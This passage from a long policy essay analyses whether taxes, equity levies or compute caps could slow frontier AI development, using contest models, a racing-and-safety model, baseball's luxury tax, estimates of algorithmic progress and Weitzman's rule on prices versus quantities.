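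A profitable laboratory could still owe little tax, because American companies can generally use past losses to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. A company with $10 billion of taxable income and at least $8 billion of past losses would pay the 21% rate on $2 billion, or $420 million.

The laboratories' suppliers and large rivals make taxable profits but pay far less than the full rate. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. One reason is that companies can immediately deduct spending on chips and on research done in the United States.

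Those deductions make the American corporate tax work much like a cash-flow tax for a profitable company. Doubling the rate would take more of Alphabet's profit, but would also double the tax Alphabet saves by deducting each chip. Alphabet might still buy fewer chips if the tax left it short of cash, though it can borrow easily.

For the tax to slow frontier AI, Congress would have to limit those deductions. Having to spread the deduction for $1 billion of chips over five years would cost a company about $69 million at a 50% tax rate, compared with $29 million at today's rate.

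The Congressional Research Service says an ordinary profits tax on oil companies has little effect on output at first, but in the long run it lowers investors' returns and reduces the supply of capital. A profits tax might therefore slow AI eventually, although a government would struggle to predict when or by how much.

### Half of every large AI company

US Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would tax AI companies' shares instead of their profits. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, chips for those centres or advanced robotics. A public fund would end up owning half of each company, or half of its AI business if the company also had other businesses. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass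 while Republicans controlled Congress.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains how the tax would work. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. A founder who owned 10 shares would still own 10, but out of 200. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the founder's stake would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion.

The levy would not change the price of compute. A $40,000 chip would still cost $40,000, and the company would keep all its cash. A plan that raised the company's value would still benefit the founder, though by only half as much. The smaller gain might make companies race less hard, but the founder would have no new reason to buy fewer chips.

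Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax, but under the bill the Treasury would also receive a free share for every new share a company issued later, including shares for employees. This could slow a developer that funds its growth by selling shares.

Suppose such a company wants to raise $10 billion for chips. Private shareholders own half of the company, and the new investor's $10 billion stake has to come out of that half. The existing private shareholders therefore lose money unless the chips add at least $20 billion to the company's value. Without the levy, $10 billion would be enough. The bill gives the Treasury half of the gain without requiring it to contribute. If the Treasury paid for its matching shares, it would share the costs, as it would under a cash-flow tax.

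A company could avoid this problem by borrowing or spending its own revenue. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, so it might not need to sell shares for some time. A smaller company would face a harsher choice at the $200 million threshold, because its owners could lose half of their stake if it sold shares once more.

### Owning the companies while trying to slow them

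The bill could slow AI more directly through the public's votes. Sanders said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A commission would choose directors for each company, and those directors could put public safety ahead of profit without fear of shareholder lawsuits.

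Half of the votes would usually be enough to block a decision but not to pass one. The bill takes half of every class of share so that founders can't keep control through special stock. Anthropic's founders, for example, plan to hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. The commission could oppose a risky training run at OpenAI, but a joint slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic might be illegal. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when every public director has the same goals.

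Voters would also have money at stake. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay each American more than $1,000 a year. If a slowdown cut the companies' value by 30%, each person would lose about $300 a year. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute warns that the government couldn't regulate these companies neutrally while owning part of them.

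The $7 trillion may be too high, because the bill would probably make the companies less valuable, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* points out. (The monthly figure in that headline is wrong.) The fund would also need cash for its payments, and the bill doesn't require it to sell any shares. If it relied on dividends to pay out $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay their private shareholders another $350 billion, leaving $700 billion less to spend on chips and research unless they borrowed to replace it.

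## Testing the levy against a race for a large prize

AI laboratories buy compute partly to stay ahead of each other, so how much each one buys depends on its rivals and on what it expects to gain by winning. In the simplest economic model of such a race, a 20% levy on every laboratory cuts compute by 17%. But if the expected prize doubles at the same time, compute rises by 67% despite the levy. In baseball, where clubs also spend to beat each other, the luxury tax seems to hold back clubs near the threshold but not the ones that spend the most.

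### A contest among equals

The economist Gordon Tullock described this kind of contest in 1980 to explain how much people spend competing for government favours. Every contestant pays, but only one wins. In the basic version, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a laboratory that buys 300 of the 1,200 units of compute in the race has a one-in-four chance.

Let *n* be the number of equal rivals, *V* the prize, *c* the cost of a unit of compute, *t* the levy rate and *x* the amount each laboratory buys. Then:

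expected profit = V × x ÷ (x + rivals' compute) − c(1 + t)x

A laboratory keeps buying until one more unit adds no more to its expected winnings than it costs. The gain from one more unit is V × rivals' compute ÷ (total compute)². If everyone buys the same amount, rivals have (n − 1)x and the total is nx, so the laboratory stops when:

V(n − 1) ÷ (n²x) = c(1 + t)

which gives:

x = V(n − 1) ÷ (n²c(1 + t))

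Here are the results for four laboratories, a prize of $80 billion and compute at $50 million a unit:

| | Units each laboratory buys | Spending per laboratory, including levy | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 300 | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| 20% levy | 250 | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| 20% levy and a doubled prize | 500 | $30 billion | $10 billion |

Each laboratory spends the same amount with the levy as without it, but the money buys less compute, by a fraction of t ÷ (1 + t). No laboratory drops out of the race, because each still expects a profit of V ÷ n². The treasury collects $2.5 billion from each laboratory, which would otherwise have spent that money on compute that mostly offset its rivals' compute.

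*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes a more general version with an exponent, R, that sets how strongly extra effort improves the odds of winning. A higher R makes every laboratory spend more, but the levy cuts compute by the same percentage at any R low enough for the laboratories to settle on a steady amount.

The price elasticity in this model is −1, a stronger response than the −0.8 or −0.4 assumed for earlier estimates. A 200% levy would cut compute by two-thirds. But tripling the prize would cancel that cut, and investors' guesses about the value of leading in AI can easily change that much. The model also does not include time, so it shows who is likely to win but not when.

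### When laboratories respond differently

Demand for compute may be much less sensitive to price if winning takes a fixed amount of it. Suppose a new model needs 300 units of compute and anything less produces nothing worth selling. Each of the four laboratories has an equal chance of winning the $80 billion prize, so its expected winnings are $20 billion, and it pays $15 billion for the compute before the levy.

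| Levy | Laboratories that can expect to cover their costs | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 4 | 1,200 units |
| 33% to 78% | 3 | 900 units |
| 78% to 167% | 2 | 600 units |
| 167% to 433% | 1 | 300 units |
| Above 433% | None | None |

The levy has no effect until it reaches 33%, when one laboratory drops out. The others then have better odds of winning the prize, so they can afford a higher levy. Total compute falls in steps as the levy rises, but at least one laboratory still buys the 300 units and builds the model until the levy passes 433%. A government that measured only total compute would think the levy had worked much earlier.

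A laboratory with a fixed budget still buys 17% less compute under a 20% levy, but doubling the prize no longer makes it buy more unless investors also give it more money. A levy is therefore more reliable when laboratories are short of cash.

Real rivals also face unequal costs. If one laboratory makes its own chips and pays $40 million per unit of compute, and another rents compute at $60 million per unit, the first wins 60% of the time in Tullock's model. A levy charged as a percentage of cost does not change those odds because it raises both costs in proportion. A fixed levy of $20 million per unit raises the costs to $60 million and $80 million, and the first laboratory's chance of winning falls to 57%.

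### Entry fees and running costs

An entry fee can protect a leader by driving out its rival. With an $80 billion prize and no levy, the leader in that example expects a profit of $28.8 billion and its rival $12.8 billion. A $15 billion licence fee would exceed the rival's expected profit, so the rival would drop out and leave the leader unopposed. Among the four equal laboratories, any fee below $5 billion would raise money without changing how much compute they bought.

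David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes a similar objection to the rules that some laboratories want for themselves, calling them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A levy on each unit of compute, with a high threshold, would avoid most of this problem because small companies would pay little or nothing.

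The effect of losing a rival depends on when laboratories pay their costs. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled companies that commit a lump sum at the start of a race, as a laboratory might to pay for a data centre. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that companies keep paying until one of them wins, as if they were renting servers.

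That change reverses the effect of adding a rival. In Loury's race, each company invests less because it is less likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's version, each company invests more because the race will probably end sooner. A laboratory that pays $1 billion a month expects to spend $20 billion on a race expected to last 20 months, but only $10 billion if a new rival cuts the expected length to 10 months. If it had already spent $20 billion on a data centre, a shorter race would save it nothing.

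In both models, the invention comes sooner when there are more rivals, so it would come later if a levy forced one laboratory out. The remaining laboratories would make up some of the lost effort in Loury's model, but would reduce their own effort in Lee and Wilde's. AI developers have both kinds of cost, so neither model is enough to predict how they would react.

### Racing and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. With capability ranging from 0 to 2, and teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, their formulas give these risks:

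| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The exact percentages mean little because the settings are made up. But they illustrate Armstrong and colleagues' findings that more teams and more information usually make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skip precautions.

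A levy that every laboratory can afford doesn't reduce the number of teams, so it may leave the pressure to cut corners unchanged. It could even increase that pressure, because when compute costs more, skipping a month of safety testing becomes a more attractive way to get ahead than buying compute. In the model, teams take fewer precautions when differences in capability matter less. Narrowing the capability range to 0 to 1 raises the risk for two teams with no information from 0% to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues didn't study taxes, and nobody knows whether a compute levy would narrow the range. But a government that taxed compute would have good reason to enforce safety testing separately.

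### Baseball's luxury tax

Major League Baseball taxes clubs for spending too much in a contest. Its 30 clubs compete for players and one championship, and since 2003 the league has charged a luxury tax on the part of a club's payroll above a threshold. The rates rise with the size of the payroll and with the number of years in a row that the club has gone over. These were the rates in 2025:

| Part of payroll | First year over | Third or later year over |
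|---|---|---|
| $241 million to $261 million | 20% | 50% |
| $261 million to $281 million | 32% | 62% |
| $281 million to $301 million | 62.5% | 95% |
| Above $301 million | 80% | 110% |

The Los Angeles Dodgers had a taxable payroll of $417.3 million that year. They owed $169.4 million in tax, made up of $10 million, $12.4 million and $19 million on the first three bands and $128 million on the payroll above them. Each extra $1 million in player salary cost them $2.1 million including the tax. They won the championship and began 2026 with almost the same payroll, $415.2 million.

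Clubs near the threshold behave differently. Toronto started 2024 with a projected payroll of $244.3 million, then traded enough players to finish at $233.9 million, just under that year's $237 million threshold. That reset its tax rates, so it paid $13.6 million when it exceeded the threshold again in 2025. Associated Press' *Dodgers to pay record $169M luxury tax* puts the saving at about $21 million, although the rates in Associated Press' *2025 Major League Baseball Luxury Tax Payrolls List* (2025) imply about $14 million.

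Atlanta, San Francisco and the Chicago Cubs also got below the tax threshold in 2025 after paying in 2024, according to Dodger Blue's *Dodgers Part Of Record Total MLB Luxury Tax Payments For 2025 Season* (2025). Newsday reports that the Cubs began 2026 $25,000 under the new threshold of $244 million. A club that goes slightly over owes very little that year, but it remains subject to the higher rates for repeat payers, which gives it a reason to stop just short.

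The league added the top band in 2022, largely to restrain Steve Cohen, the wealthy owner of the New York Mets. The band may have had some effect, since the Mets' payroll fell from $374.7 million in 2023 to about $347 million in each of the next two years, but it opened 2026 at $379.2 million. The total tax bill for all clubs nearly doubled, from $209.8 million in 2023 to $402.6 million in 2025.

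The payroll gap between the highest- and lowest-spending clubs first shrank and then grew. According to the league's *Breaking down team payroll disparity in MLB*, the five highest payrolls averaged 4.4 times the five lowest in 1999, 2.6 times in 2018 and 4.8 times in 2025. The league now wants a payroll cap, so it has a reason to emphasise the tax's failure. These figures also can't isolate the tax's effect, because nobody can observe what clubs would have spent without it, and clubs well over the tax threshold can also lose places in the draft for new players.

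A growing prize probably explains part of the weak response. Blum (2026), in *MLB owners propose a salary cap for the first time*, reports the league's calculation that its revenue has grown 247% since 2003 and player payroll 149%. Spending more doesn't guarantee winning. The Mets missed the playoffs in 2025, and the 2026 final was the first since 1991 between two clubs with payrolls in the bottom half.

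An important difference between baseball and AI is that the number of top players is nearly fixed, so if every club bids less, the same players play for lower salaries. The supply of chips can also be nearly fixed during a shortage, when manufacturers may absorb part of a levy to keep selling every chip they make. Over several years, lower prices could lead manufacturers to make fewer chips, which would come closer to a real slowdown.

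### AI spending while costs were rising

AI companies faced higher costs in 2026 even without a levy. Memory chips became much more expensive from late 2025, and electricity prices rose in some areas with many data centres. Yet the largest technology companies planned to spend more. In February 2026 Alphabet told investors it expected to invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, about twice as much as in 2025.

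AI companies' revenue and hopes for the future were growing quickly as prices rose, which could have hidden the effect of higher prices on their purchases. In the example with four laboratories, if the price rises by 20% and the prize doubles, spending doubles and compute rises by 67%. The price rise still reduces compute, which would otherwise have doubled.

Investment plans are also in dollars rather than chips. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price doubles, a company could spend 20% more on servers and get no extra computing power. AI companies' own orders also helped push up memory prices, so high prices and heavy buying would appear together even if each company bought less than it would have at lower prices. Economists who study cigarettes avoid this problem by looking at tax changes. A study of AI spending would need a price rise that AI demand did not cause,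 such as one from a factory fire, and would have to account for growing revenue.

### Would laboratories accept a levy they all had to pay?

A levy on every laboratory might appeal to companies that want to slow down but fear losing ground. In the four-laboratory example, if one laboratory halves its compute and the others don't, its chance of winning falls from 25% to 14%. If all four halve their compute, each still has a 25% chance. A levy of 100% would lead all four to do this, and in the model it wouldn't reduce any laboratory's expected profit.

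Many people in the industry describe the same fear. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress.

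Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to match Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

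An agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers brought within days of those statements, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to slow AI. A tax doesn't require companies to agree with each other. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law.

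Anthropic has since slowed somewhat on its own. In November Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. He also called for a law requiring laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people.

These statements are evidence that the companies would accept rules binding everyone, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a tax. If the four laboratories agreed to buy 250 units each instead of 300, each would spend $12.5 billion and its expected profit would rise from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. A 20% levy would also reduce purchases to 250 units each, but the treasury would get the extra $2.5 billion per laboratory. Even a laboratory that sincerely wants to slow down therefore has a financial reason to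 prefer a limit to a levy.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic's delay was sincere. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, and that nobody outside the company could check either the original date or the new one. But Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its investor filing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

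### Would a price reassure each laboratory about the others?

Under a levy, a laboratory knows what its rivals pay for compute but not how much they will buy. Suppose two equal laboratories compete for an $80 billion prize, with compute at $50 million a unit. Each buys 400 units without a levy and 333 with a 20% levy. If one of them then decides the prize is worth $160 billion, it buys 593 units despite the levy, while the other drops to 296. The more ambitious laboratory now has a two-in-three chance of winning, whereas a limit of 333 units would have prevented it from buying more.

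Baseball's owners have had this problem for more than 20 years. They agreed on a tax to restrain each other, but many clubs think it has had little or no effect on the Dodgers and the Mets. In May 2026 the owners proposed a cap of $245.3 million, and on 2 December they locked out the players after talks over a cap failed. The players' union says the owners really want higher profits. That may well be true, since a cap would save them money, just as an agreed limit would save the laboratories money. Still, under a levy, a cautious laboratory might make the same complaint about a richer rival that the smaller clubs make about the Dodgers.

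An agreed limit helps only if laboratories keep to it. If the four laboratories promised to buy 150 units of compute each, one that secretly bought 300 would raise its chance of winning from 25% to 40%. The higher chance is worth $12 billion, and the extra compute costs $7.5 billion. Under a levy, a laboratory can openly buy as much as it likes, but it can still hide compute to avoid the tax. Either policy therefore needs inspectors who can count chips and check how they are used.

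There are not yet enough inspectors. The companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but those auditors will monitor the safety of models rather than how much compute the companies use. A tax office that collected compute figures would need to be careful with them, because Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that telling each laboratory exactly how close its rivals are could make the race more dangerous. The office could confirm that every laboratory had paid without publishing how much compute each one used.

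Rivals that don't pay the levy are harder to deal with. In a contest between two equal laboratories, a 300% levy on only one of them cuts that laboratory's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A levy might persuade American laboratories that they are slowing down together, but it can't assure them that developers the American government doesn't tax are slowing down too.

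## Keeping a levy ahead of falling costs, and when a cap works better

Even a levy that every developer paid would weaken over time, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability is falling fast. At plausible rates of progress, a constant 20% levy on compute would delay frontier AI by about 25 days, and that delay would not grow between the first year and the tenth. To freeze progress with a tax alone, a government would have to multiply the price of compute, including the tax, by about 15 every year. A cap on compute would need smaller adjustments, although much progress would continue under it.

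### How fast the costs are falling

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. Most of this growth comes from spending, since training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year without taking a larger share of the world's chips.

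Each dollar also buys more computing. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates an improvement of 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The improvement was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then much faster as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using a longer record, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that performance in a number format common in AI doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years, which implies a similar gain of 41% in performance per dollar each year.

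Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. More recently, Ho, Denain and colleagues placed 179 models on a single capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They estimated how much capability extra compute adds from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. Frontier models were gaining about 0.3 points a year more than compute could explain. Gaining 0.3 points with an unchanged recipe would have taken about six times as much compute, so they estimated algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. The estimate ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which LLaMA family they used.

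The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, published higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). A MIRI researcher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. The median improvement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The researcher's own forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

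A reader of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually wasteful models accounted for the result. Removing them left the median at 16-fold a year and lowered the average only to 44-fold. The reader's other objection is harder to answer, because the method's estimates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the score chosen.

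MIRI's estimate measures how quickly it gets cheaper to repeat an advance. That cost falls faster than the cost of making the next advance, because followers can learn from the leader. The estimate is therefore more useful for judging how soon small companies could evade a limit than how long a levy would delay the leader. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for overall software progress, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy.

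### A fixed tax per FLOP rises and falls at once

Suppose 10¹⁸ FLOP of compute costs $1 and a government adds a tax fixed in law at 20 cents. Epoch AI estimates that chips deliver 45% more computing per dollar each year, without adjusting for inflation. After three years at that rate, the pre-tax price falls to about 33 cents, and the tax rises from 20% of that price to 61%.

But a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start needs only a twenty-seventh as much three years later, if algorithms improve threefold a year. Here is what the same capability costs a developer:

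| | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Price before tax | $100 million | $1.2 million |
| Tax | $20 million | $0.74 million |

The developer's effective tax rate triples, but its tax bill falls to a twenty-seventh of what it was. Under a percentage levy, the bill would fall even faster, to about $240,000. A fixed charge per FLOP is therefore the better choice for a government that doesn't expect to keep its levy up to date, but neither kind of levy will keep a capability expensive.

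### The delay from a constant levy

Suppose effective compute (physical compute times algorithmic efficiency) grows *g*-fold a year, and that a levy at rate *t* leaves the developer's budget unchanged, as the simplest model of a contest between laboratories predicts. The developer then buys 1 ÷ (1 + t) as much compute as it would have bought. It makes up the difference after *d* years of growth, when:

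g^d = 1 + t

Taking logarithms gives:

delay in years = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, *g* is 15. A 20% levy then causes a delay of 0.182 ÷ 2.708, or 0.067 years, which is 25 days. The table gives the delay for other levies and rates of progress:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 20% levy | 100% levy | 300% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
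| 5× (compute only) | 41 days | 157 days | 314 days |
| 15× (algorithms improve 3×) | 25 days | 93 days | 187 days |
| 30× (algorithms improve 6×) | 20 days | 74 days | 149 days |
| 50× (algorithms improve 10×) | 17 days | 65 days | 129 days |

By Ho and colleagues' measure, frontier models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. A 25-day delay sets them back by about a fifteenth of that improvement.

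The disagreement over algorithmic progress matters less here than its size suggests. Across Ho and colleagues' full range, from no improvement to fiftyfold, the delay from a 100% levy falls only from 157 days to 46. Ignoring algorithms altogether is a more serious mistake. The earlier estimate of a year's delay from a 300% levy was based on compute tripling annually and algorithms not improving. If effective compute instead grows 15-fold a year, with the same elasticity of −0.8, the delay is about five months. Faster progress also shortens the delay from a smaller levy by about 60%.

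The formula could still overstate the delay. If chip makers absorbed half of a 20% levy, the delay would be 13 days, and if investors covered the whole levy, there would be no delay.

It could also understate the delay, because it assumes that the levy doesn't change the growth rate. Calero points out that a levy could slow growth by reducing the revenue that attracts investors. If a 20% levy reduced the growth of a developer's compute from fivefold to fourfold a year, the delay would be 55 days after one year and 115 days after three, and it would keep growing by about a month each year.

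Taxing experiments could have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a literature review and some small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, a levy on all R&D compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of the next model. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it could easily matter more than anything in the table.

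### How fast a tax would have to rise

To hold effective compute constant, the taxed price has to grow as fast as effective compute would have grown without the tax. This means multiplying (1 + t) by *g* every year. If the tax starts at zero and *g* is 15, the rate would have to be 1,400% after one year and 22,400% after two. Even if *g* is 5, it would have to be 400% and then 2,400%.

Slowing to half speed requires a lower tax, because the taxed price has to grow only by the square root of *g* each year. At 15-fold growth, the tax rate would be about 290% after one year, 1,400% after two and 5,700% after three. These rates still assume that developers respond to enormous taxes as they would to small ones. A 1,400% levy would also make smuggling chips far more profitable than it is today.

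Here are some of the steepest sustained increases in carbon and tobacco taxes:

| Tax | Increase | Average rise a year |
|---|---|---|
| France's carbon tax, 2014–2018 | €7 to €44.60 a tonne | 59% |
| Britain's Carbon Price Support, 2013–2017 | €5.9 to €26 a tonne | 45% |
| Canada's consumer carbon charge, 2019–2024 | C$20 to C$80 a tonne | 32% |
| Sweden's standard carbon tax, 2000–2004 | SEK 370 to SEK 910 a tonne | 25% |
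| Australia's tobacco duty, 2013–2020 | Eight rises of 12.5%, plus indexation to wages | Over 12.5% |

Protests stopped the French increases, Canada abolished its consumer charge, and smugglers now supply much of Australia's tobacco.

The table also makes these taxes look like better models for AI than they are, because it shows growth in the tax rather than in the price buyers pay. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, so France's tax at its 2018 rate added about 10 cents to a litre that cost around €1.50. Four years of steep tax increases had raised the price of petrol by perhaps 6%.

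Governments have occasionally raised a tax much more in a single step. The US, for example, raised its tax on roll-your-own tobacco 22-fold, and manufacturers responded by relabeling it as pipe tobacco.

A legislature that votes on the rate once a year would struggle to keep up with AI. Calero suggests writing the adjustments into law in advance, either as a planned path that officials can override or as triggers that tighten the limits when some measure of progress passes a set level. This would spare lawmakers an annual vote, but companies would have good reason to lobby over how progress is measured and to influence the results.

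### Would a levy speed up the search for better algorithms?

A levy on compute makes efficiency research more profitable, so algorithms might improve faster than they would without one. Economists call this induced innovation. The best evidence comes from Europe's carbon market. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) estimated the market's effect on patents in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, using the rules that determined which plants had to join. Regulated companies produced as much as 10% more low-carbon inventions. They didn't file fewer patents for other technologies, and companies outside the market didn't change their behaviour.

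Low-carbon patenting rose by just under 1% across Europe, which implies that the regulated companies accounted for only about a tenth of all low-carbon patenting. An AI levy would cover the companies responsible for much of the progress at the frontier, so the same response from them would have a larger overall effect.

Suppose a levy made algorithmic progress 10% faster on a logarithmic scale, raising it from 3-fold to about 3.35-fold a year. The extra progress would cancel a 20% levy after about 20 months, after which the developer would be ahead of where it would have been without the tax. Cancelling a 100% levy would take more than six years. Patents are a rough measure of innovation and the carbon price was low at the time, so this calculation only shows that a modest response could cancel a modest levy.

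American restrictions on chip exports to China look like a more direct test. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that they pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built models that use only part of their network for each token and compress what they hold in memory. In January 2025 Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly in line with the industry's existing trend of falling costs. He supports the export controls and runs a competitor, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but his point is hard to dismiss. If algorithms improve between threefold and tenfold a year everywhere, a company that matches last year's best model should need far less compute than the leader did.

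Companies with plenty of chips have become more efficient too. *AI Cap-and-Trade* itself reports that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. DeepSeek may also have learned from American models. The claim can't be tested properly because no similar group of Chinese developers has unrestricted access to chips.

### Progress stored up behind a brake

Chips and algorithms keep improving while a government restrains AI training. Calero calls the unused improvement an overhang and warns that capabilities could jump when the restraint ends.

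Suppose a developer's largest training run uses 100 units of compute. A government bans larger runs for a year, during which the developer could otherwise have increased its largest run to 500 units. Its algorithms still improve threefold, so its effective compute reaches 300. The day the ban ends, it can use 500 units with the improved algorithms, for an effective total of 1,500, the same as it would have had without the ban.

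How useful the year was depends on the level at which a dangerous capability appears. The ban postpones the capability by about six months if it appears at 400 effective units, but not at all if it appears at 2,000. Calero therefore thinks a six-month pause would achieve little if it came too early. He would rather slow progress during what he calls the critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study it but are not yet dangerous.

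A levy can store up progress in the same way. If a government repealed a 100% levy, developers could soon buy twice as much compute with the same money, and the 93-day delay would disappear. But while the levy lasts, developers that expect more from AI will pay more tax to buy more compute, so less progress is held back to arrive all at once after a repeal. Calero calls this a pressure release valve and admits that it also makes the levy less effective at slowing AI over time.

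A real jump would probably be less sudden than the one in the example. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so developers that had stopped building during the slowdown would need time to restart. Calero adds that a slowdown lasting several years would reduce orders for chips, and chips would then improve more slowly. But companies that had kept building data centres to serve customers could switch them to training almost immediately.

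The stored-up progress also makes a limit harder to enforce. If chips improve 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $11 million in three years. If algorithms improve sixfold each year instead, it will cost about $1.4 million. Many more companies could then afford a training run that breaks the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute, or a large share from the beginning.

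### Weitzman's rule

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to choose between a tax, which fixes a price, and a cap, which fixes a quantity, when the government doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back.

Suppose the first unit of compute is worth either $80 million or $120 million more to laboratories than it costs, with even odds, and each further unit is worth $1 million less than the one before. The government has to set its policy before it learns which is true. A tax of $40 million a unit leads laboratories to buy 40 units if demand turns out to be low and 80 if it is high. A cap of 60 units gives 60 either way. The table shows how much worse each policy does, on average, than the best choice a fully informed government could make:

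| Harm from each unit | Loss with the tax | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million, however many units laboratories use | None | $200 million |
| Nothing up to the 40th unit, then $2 million more with each one | $267 million | $67 million |

When every unit does the same harm, a tax equal to that harm works perfectly, because laboratories buy a unit only if it is worth more to them than the harm it does. When the harm from each extra unit rises steeply, an unexpected 20 units do a lot of damage, so a cap is safer. Under Weitzman's rule, a tax is better if the harm from an extra unit rises more slowly than the value of that unit falls, and a cap is better if the harm rises faster.

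Under this rule, a tax usually suits carbon better than a cap. Warming depends on all the carbon dioxide that has built up in the air, so one year's emissions barely change the harm done by the next tonne.

Now suppose compute does no harm up to 60 units but causes a $10 billion disaster beyond that. With the $40 million tax, there is an even chance that demand is high and laboratories buy 80 units. A tax of $60 million would prevent this, but if demand were low, laboratories would buy only 20 units and lose $1.6 billion of harmless research. A cap of 60 units would avoid the disaster without that loss. Calero recommends caps for misalignment and catastrophic misuse because he expects those harms to arrive suddenly.

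This argument for a cap depends on the government knowing roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 units, each extra unit in that range adds a 0.5% chance of disaster, or $50 million of expected harm. This expected harm is the same for every unit, so Weitzman's rule favours a tax again.

But laboratories will probably want the most compute when their models are becoming much more capable, which may also be when the risk is highest. Under a tax, they would buy more compute then. A cap would prevent that and also assure each laboratory that its rivals faced the same limit.

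### A cap with a rising tax beneath it

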